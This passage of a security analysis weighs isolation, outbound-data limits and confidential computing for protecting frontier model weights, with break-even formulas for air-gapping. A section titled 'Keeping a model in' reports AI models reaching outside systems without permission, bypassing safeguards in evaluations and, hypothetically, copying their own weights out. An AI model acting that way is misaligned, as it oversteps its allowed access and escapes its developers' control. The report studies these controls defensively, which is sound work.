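A thief could hardly take over all the traffic, since users would notice that they had stopped getting answers. If he hid the weights in 1 percent of it, the theft would take nearly eight years instead of 29 days. This gives the developer a good reason to inspect the content of outgoing traffic as well as measure its volume.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests several ways to reduce the legitimate traffic. Many models write long working notes before they answer, and the enclave can delete these notes before sending the answer. If the notes made up nine-tenths of the 100,000 tokens, deleting them would let the developer lower the limit by 90 percent, which would raise the minimum time for a theft from 29 days to about 290. The developer can also move systems that exchange a lot of data with the model into the enclave. For experiments,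 the model can send out a short plan, and a weaker model outside can write the code.

The limit has to apply to all copies of the model combined. If a developer keeps copies in ten enclaves and each may send 1 megabit per second, a thief who gets into all of them can copy a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in just over nine days. A limit also does little to prevent distillation, in which a thief trains his own model on the answers of a better one without needing its weights. The imitation will probably be worse than the original.

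These calculations suggest that an output limit is most practical for models that work mostly inside the company. The task force's main use case is a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose model is more valuable for doing research than as a product. Such a model can read enormous amounts of data within the enclave and send out only code, plans and results. A fairly low limit would also accommodate a model used by a few hundred analysts, but not a public chatbot with millions of users. Video is harder still, since a single stream at 5 megabits per second carries more data than the entire 100,000-token service. The task force acknowledges that its limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that other developers need different controls.

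### Limits at a connected company

Anthropic limits outbound data without using an air gap. It announced the limits on May 22, 2025, as part of stricter protections for its Claude Opus 4 model (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company restricts how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its model weights, and its security systems can block the traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

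Anthropic called these controls "preliminary" and gave no figure for the limit. It expected to lower its limits over time until even a thief who had taken over much of the company's network would find it very difficult to get the weights out before anyone noticed. The limits were among more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights.

To set a limit, Anthropic had to find out how data normally left its systems, and it says this also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. That seems believable, given how little the CIA could learn from its records about the size of its Vault 7 loss.

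A connected company has to allow more legitimate traffic than an enclave does. If it serves customers from several data centers, for example, it has to send each center the complete weights of every new model. Under a limit of 100 megabits per second, each delivery of the example model would take 22 hours. The company will probably want an exception for these deliveries, and a thief could try to disguise a transfer as one of them. A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from copying the weights to a drive.

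Anthropic aimed the controls mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's policy on who the protections should stop. The list includes organized criminals, corporate spies and state programs that attack many targets with familiar techniques, but excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Such insiders are best placed to get around a limit, because an administrator who is allowed to change the setting can raise it. The task force's demand for a limit in hardware partly addresses this problem, though someone still has to guard the hardware.

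### A data center for finished models

In August 2026, RAND published a design for data centers that only run trained models. The design is meant to reach SL5 and to protect users' questions and the model's answers as well as its weights and algorithms.

The design divides the system into separate parts, so an attacker who breaks into one doesn't automatically reach the others. Data diodes control some of the paths. A facility that answers questions must still have a path out, so diodes alone can't stop someone from hiding pieces of the weights in the answers.

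RAND also wants engineers to formally verify the most important components, including the rules by which the separate parts communicate. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design always has a certain property, such as never sending data from one part to another without permission. Testing can't give the same assurance. A component with a 64-bit input has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all.

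A proof covers only the properties that someone specified, and it assumes that the finished hardware matches the design. It wouldn't rule out a signal leaking through the wall or a chip altered in the factory. Proofs are much easier for small, simple components, which is presumably why RAND recommends building only the features the facility needs. Changing a verified component may require a new proof, so it makes sense that the software is largely fixed.

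Because of these limits and restricted physical access, RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. For these uses, a model that stays the same for months may be acceptable, and there are probably few enough users for a low outbound limit.

RAND considers the technology proven but also recommends that developers begin detailed design and prototyping. The individual parts may well be proven, but that doesn't show how well they would work together or what they would cost. The facility would also protect a model only after it arrived. A thief could instead copy the weights during training, when hundreds of researchers may be working on the model.

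### Encrypting weights while a chip uses them

*Confidential Inference Paper*, a technical paper on Anthropic's website, explains that a chip has to decrypt weights before it can use them, because methods for calculating with encrypted weights are not yet fast enough for AI. Confidential computing is a compromise that keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except in a protected part of the processor, which even the server's administrator can't read.

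In the version that the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* asks for, the weights would reach an AI chip in five steps:

1. When the chip starts up, it records which built-in software it is running and signs the record with a key that the manufacturer put into the hardware.
2. The developer's systems check the signature and confirm that the software is an approved version.
3. If it is, they send the weights to the chip in encrypted form.
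4. The chip blocks the rest of the server from its memory and decrypts the weights.
5. The chip encrypts whatever it sends back before it lets the server read it.

Confidential computing is most useful when the parties don't trust one another. A developer that rents servers from a cloud company might not want the cloud company's staff to see its weights, and the developer's customers might not want either company to see their questions. Confidential computing can protect both the weights and the questions without requiring anyone to work behind an air gap.

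An insider who can approve software could still approve a program that sends the weights out. A thief might also combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, in an order that leaks the weights, and the task force found that current products can't prevent this. It suggests two remedies. A chip could accept operations only in an approved order, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Alternatively, engineers could merge small operations into larger programs and check that these don't leak anything, alone or together.

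The task force lists other gaps in the products then on sale. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, so an attacker who compromises that processor may also gain access to the weights on the AI chip. Commercial products also aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. In 2025 researchers published several attacks in which someone with physical access to a server got past the protections of widely used processors.

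The physical attacks matter a great deal if the attacker is a state that can bribe a technician. Guards, locks and two-person rules make it harder for a bribed technician to reach the server, so confidential computing works better as an addition to a guarded enclave than as a substitute for one. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would also require AI chips to resist tampering, perhaps by erasing their secrets when opened. It is unclear whether chips that meet all of these requirements will be available by the time developers need them.

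Manufacturers are closing some of the gaps. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, announced at CES 2026, encrypts data on every connection among its 72 AI chips and 36 main processors. That should make it harder to steal data by tapping a cable inside the rack, but it might not stop an attack on the chip itself. A frontier training run also uses many racks, and the connections between them need protection too.

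Buyers seem to find the technology difficult. In a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, 18 percent of organizations used confidential computing in production and 57 percent were trying it out, according to VentureBeat. But 84 percent of respondents reported problems with confirming that a chip is genuine and runs approved software, the second step in the list above. The consortium promotes confidential computing, so it may have surveyed unusually keen organizations, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

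### Keeping a model in

In October 2026, after their models had reached outside systems without permission, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced limits on the models' internet access.

OpenAI described its policy on October 23, after the pause in September. Its models train in the "offline world" of stored web pages. According to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*, they also practice in simulated internet environments. These may make up for some of what stored pages lack, such as a server that responds. Engadget reports that agents can communicate only with other authorized agents.

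OpenAI says it must always be able to keep a frontier model from gaining "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet", as quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet To Prevent Rogue*. Clubic reports that OpenAI now tests its barriers against that standard with a simulated attack before each frontier training run. The results form part of the "safety cases" OpenAI uses to decide whether training can go ahead, according to a company statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. Repeating the test could make the policy much stronger than a one-time disconnection, because engineers keep changing the training environment and any change could open a new hole. However, the decision stays with the company that wants to train the model.

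Anthropic had announced its own restriction two weeks earlier, on October 9. It covers a different activity, though news reports sometimes treat the two measures as equivalent. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is restricting live internet access during internal evaluations, the tests a company runs on its models, until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic also stopped using some public evaluations or moved them offline.

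The Tribune reports two further changes at Anthropic. The company has built tools that detect and block unsafe behavior online, and in tests they blocked every incident it had reported. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because Anthropic already knew about those incidents and the next one may look different. Anthropic is also removing or repairing training environments that reward a model for getting around restrictions. Unlike a barrier, this will make the model less inclined to look for a way out, if it works.

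None of these measures is mainly a defense against spies, who could still use the connections that OpenAI's researchers use to control their experiments. The table compares training offline with keeping the weights behind a low limit on outbound data.

| Event | Offline training | Low outbound limit |
|---|---|---|
| A spy uses a researcher's account to copy the weights | Little help | Slows him greatly |
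| A model tries to copy its own weights to an outside server | Blocks the direct route | Slows it greatly |
| A model tries to attack another company's website | Blocks the direct route | Little help |
| A spy steals a page about a training method | Little help | Little help |

A limit on outbound data does almost nothing to stop a model from attacking other people's computers, because the commands are so short. At 10 kilobits per second, ten kilobytes of commands would get through in eight seconds. Even if offline training works perfectly, a thief can still copy the weights over a connection that the model can't use. A developer worried about both dangers needs both measures, but can adopt them without putting its whole staff behind an air gap.

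Offline training also protects outsiders only while a model is in training. OpenAI builds many of its recent models to power agents such as Dots, which Engadget describes as browsing the web and using apps on a customer's behalf. Such a model learns to browse in a copy of the internet, where its mistakes can't hurt anyone, but it works on the live internet once the company releases it.

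## When isolation pays

Isolation pays when the loss it prevents is larger than everything it costs. A developer should isolate a system if

p × L > B + R + D,

where p is the amount by which isolation lowers the chance of theft. The other terms are costs that fall on different people.

| Term | Meaning | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| L | Loss from a theft | The company loses part of its lead, its country may lose a military or economic advantage, and anyone may suffer if the thief misuses the model |
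| B | Extra cost of building | The company, or taxpayers if the government pays |
| R | Extra cost of running the site, including guards, vetting and higher pay | The company, or taxpayers |
| D | Cost of delay | The company falls behind competitors, its country may fall behind others, and customers wait longer for better models |

The value of p depends on what the developer would do instead. Suppose that isolation would cut the chance of theft from 60 to 20 percent, but that cheaper controls would already cut it to 35 percent. Isolation then deserves credit for only 15 of those 40 percentage points. (These figures are invented, as are those in the other examples below unless a source is named.)

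A company and its country can apply the same rule and reach opposite answers. Suppose p is 0.4, isolation costs $5 billion, and a theft would cost the company $5 billion, the rest of its country $10 billion and the rest of the world $5 billion. The company gains only 0.4 × $5 billion = $2 billion from isolating, so it won't. The country, including the company, gains 0.4 × $15 billion = $6 billion, so it should want the company to isolate and could offer to pay $3 billion of the cost. Nevo and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report, both expect private firms to underinvest in security for this reason.

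The rule covers only theft. A developer that also fears sabotage can add a second term to the left side, with its own probability and loss.

### The rule in months

Nobody knows L in dollars, so a developer in a race may find it easier to count in months. Suppose that a theft would hand a rival m months of progress and that isolation would delay the developer by d months. If the chance of theft is q₀ without isolation and q₁ with it, the developer expects to lose q₀ × m months of its lead in the first case and q₁ × m + d in the second. Isolation therefore preserves more of the lead if

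d < (q₀ − q₁) × m = p × m.

With p at 0.4 and m at 6, the break-even delay is 2.4 months, which is how much time a developer loses if its research slows by 20 percent for a year.

| Fall in the chance of theft (p) | m = 2 months | m = 4 months | m = 6 months | m = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

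The break-even delay is p times m, so errors in the two estimates multiply. If the true values of p and m could each be half or twice the estimates of 0.4 and 6, the delay could be from 0.6 to 9.6 months.

The formula also assumes that only one rival matters. A delayed company loses ground to every competitor, including those that would never steal anything. Its country may care only about the foreign rival, but the country must then count every company that rival could steal from. In the earlier example of four equally good companies, each with a 50 percent chance of theft, isolating one of them lowered the chance that a foreign service got at least one model from 94 to 88 percent. With m at 6, that justifies a delay of about ten days. Isolating all four lowered the chance to 19 percent, which justifies about four and a half months, and the companies would lose no ground to one another if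 isolation slowed them equally.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

The lag between closed models, whose weights the developer keeps secret, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives a rough idea of m. A thief who steals a closed model has an advantage only until an equally good one is free. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

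Epoch's test is fairly generous to open models. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and found the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. An open model counted as having caught up even if it beat the older closed model in only 5 percent of comparisons on resampled benchmark results. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in capability was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

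Other estimates put the gap both lower and higher. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used a different index and calculated that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, though the best closed model was still well ahead of both. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that outside companies may run open models badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. Epoch agrees that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and adds that leading companies don't always release their best models.

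If the true lag of open models is between four and eight months, a p of 0.4 justifies a delay of 1.6 to 3.2 months. But that lag is only a proxy for m. A rival with good closed models of its own gains less from a theft, while any thief gains more by taking the model before its release or using it to speed up its own research. Working 50 percent faster for four months, for example, would put the thief another two months ahead.

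### When the harm outlasts the lead

These short lags suggest that stolen weights lose their value quickly. That is probably true of an ordinary commercial model, and a company would be making a mistake if it gave up half a year of progress to protect one.

The theft of a model with dangerous abilities is different because the developer can never get the stolen copy back. RAND warned in its 2024 report that stolen weights give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The thief can wait, sell copies, or use the model for an attack whose effects last much longer than any developer's lead.

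How much harm the theft adds still depends partly on what else is available. If misuse would cause h dollars of expected harm a month, and g months would pass before others could do the same damage without the stolen model, the theft adds roughly

h × g.

At $1 billion a month, that is $4 billion if an equally dangerous open model is four months away, and $36 billion if it is three years away. We can't tell from Epoch's four-month figure which gap is more realistic, because its index measures general performance. Open models might be much further behind at designing weapons, for example, and their developers might remove such abilities before releasing the weights. Even a short gap could matter if defenders used it to fix the software flaws the model can exploit.

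The short lag is therefore a good argument against long delays when a developer mainly fears losing its lead, but a much weaker one when the model could help someone kill many people, because h could then be enormous.

### Four assets compared

A developer doesn't have to give one answer for the whole company.

| Asset | Traffic across the boundary | People who need access | How long its value lasts |
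|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Almost none | A handful of custodians | Months, or years if the model is dangerous |
| Internal inference (running finished models for staff) | Questions in, answers out | Many users, but few who touch the weights | The same as stored weights |
| Large training runs | Data in, results out, and far more traffic inside | Perhaps hundreds of researchers and technicians | Somewhat longer, since a thief gets the model before its release |
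| Researchers and their know-how | Constant and varied, in both directions | Everyone who does the research | Weeks to years |

Storage, internal inference and training may all hold copies of the same weights, and a thief needs only one. Suppose each system has an independent 20 percent chance of losing the weights, and isolation cuts this to 2 percent. Isolating one system lowers the chance of at least one theft from 49 percent to 37 percent, isolating a second lowers it to 23 percent, and isolating the third lowers it to 6 percent. With m at 6, the three steps justify delays of about 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0 months. The third step is worth the most because it removes the thief's last easy target, so a developer that isolates only two systems gets less than two-thirds of the benefit.

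**Stored weights** pass this test easily, since fetching a copy from an isolated store takes hours. But a training run keeps producing more of them as checkpoints, the snapshots that let it restart after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that checkpoints are also portable copies of the model. Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so the latest checkpoint has to stay within reach of the cluster. The developer can still isolate finished models and older checkpoints.

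**Internal inference** is worth isolating if doing so delays research by less than 0.8 months, which is equivalent to slowing it by about 7 percent for a year. A reliable service that researchers can query from their desks might cause much less delay than that. One that is often unavailable, or that makes people walk to a special room, could easily cause more.

**Large training runs** are a less clear case. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, most of the traffic in a training cluster passes between its own machines, so cutting the outside connections disrupts less than the total volume would suggest. On these figures, isolating a six-month run is worthwhile if it lengthens the run by less than about 17 percent. Isolation may be much worse for a developer that can't get enough electricity at one site. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links data centers over dedicated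 fiber to train a model together, an arrangement that the proposed weight enclaves would forbid. Such a developer might have to train a smaller model if it isolated the run. That could still be worthwhile if theft of the larger model would be dangerous.

**Researchers and their know-how** are the hardest case, because methods can be worth more than weights but an air gap protects them less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some methods give an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years. A stolen method can also improve every later model the thief trains, if he has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Their example is training chatbots on human feedback. Someone who stole this technique before it was published would not have had a finished model, but could have made each of his own models much more useful.

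People can pass on such ideas in conversation. The experts the RAND team consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible even for weak attackers. If isolating every researcher lowers the chance of losing a method by only 10 percentage points, and the method is worth 12 months, the break-even delay is 1.2 months. That is half the delay a 20 percent slowdown causes in a year.

The result changes if the developer isolates only the people who work on its most durable secrets. Suppose 50 researchers know a method that would save a rival 24 months. The break-even delay then doubles to 2.4 months. Even if those 50 produce half the company's progress, slowing them by 20 percent for a year delays the company by only 1.2 months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at their second-highest security level and its methods at their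 second-lowest.

### Building before the need is certain

A developer often learns what a model can do only after training it, which is too late to start building. On Nevo's timetable building takes up to three years, against six months for a developer that has prepared as the SL5 Task Force proposes. Suppose a dangerous model has a 3 percent chance of being stolen each month until its developer isolates it. The chance of theft is

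1 − 0.97^36 ≈ 67 percent

if the developer starts building only then and takes three years, and about 17 percent if it needs six months. Preparation therefore lowers the chance of theft by about 50 percentage points. If the loss would be $20 billion, being prepared is worth $10 billion.

That money is wasted if no such model appears. If preparing costs $1 billion, it is worth doing as long as the chance of needing the facility is above 10 percent. That threshold rises to 20 percent if there is only an even chance that the company's leaders would start using the facility in time.

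Waiting also makes the work more expensive. IAPS argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to build in than to add later, and that some have to be there from the start. It reports that data center operators' spending on physical assets in the United States rose 40 percent from 2022 to 2024, with hundreds of billions of dollars a year planned. A developer may have to convert or replace any ordinary site it completes in the meantime. IAPS expects energy shortages and slow permitting to push many new sites outside the West, where they would be especially vulnerable.

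There are also reasons to wait, since better security chips may arrive, or open models may catch up so quickly that there is less to protect. A facility built around today's hardware could then be obsolete before anyone needs it. This is a reason to start with things that take a long time to obtain but are unlikely to go out of date, such as a suitable site, vetted staff and space for shielding. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly advise companies that might eventually need the highest security levels to plan now for buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks, even if full protection is years away.

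### Official guidance and pilot projects

The US standards agency NIST doesn't recommend isolating AI data centers in general. In its July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson say sensitive training data may require measures such as encryption, strict access rules and "sometimes physical air-gapping". They suggest limiting how fast data can enter and leave some high-security data centers. They mainly advise adopting "zero trust", which means checking every user, device and program continually because an attacker may already be inside. They combine this with protected processors, close monitoring and human approval for critical actions, and want operators to design security in from the beginning.

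The draft is only weak evidence against isolation. Guo and Tomlinson mostly describe data centers that serve outside customers and fetch outside data, and they leave buildings and staff to a separate project. They don't estimate the chance of theft or the cost of delay, which a developer has to weigh against each other. NIST took comments on the draft until September 25 and may still change it. Guo and Tomlinson also write that AI data centers lack established security standards. Others are working on some. The agenda that NIST (2026) published for a July workshop includes a talk by Thiergart on SL5 and one from RAND on a standard for SL3.

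*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a RAND slide deck from March (Comer and Young, 2026), starts with the losses to be prevented and then removes every step and feature the data center can do without. The result is a narrow-purpose facility with custom-built systems, fixed software, no networking, restricted physical deliveries and very few people on site. Users would have to accept delays and interruptions. Comer and Young think that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". They also say that agreeing on strategy first lets executives act in days instead of months, though they were presenting their own method.

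Researchers could hardly work under those conditions, but someone who sends occasional questions to a finished model might manage. RAND's August 2026 design for inference data centers has similar restrictions. The pilots Nevo proposes would also run only finished models, and the government could use these pilots to test individual parts of SL5, train staff and handle its own sensitive work. A small inference site costs less to build and delays nobody's research, so it doesn't have to prevent much loss to be worthwhile. However, it protects only the copies of a model inside it, so it also prevents less loss.

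Pilots could also help measure p. Nevo proposes that the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. If the agencies ran the same attacks against a pilot and a connected data center, the difference in success rates would be an estimate of p. If they succeeded in two of ten attempts against the pilot and six of ten against the connected site, the estimate would be 0.4. With so few attempts, however, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.8, and making ten attempts on each site would take two and a half years at one per quarter. A pilot that only runs finished models would also provide little evidence of how much isolation slows training.
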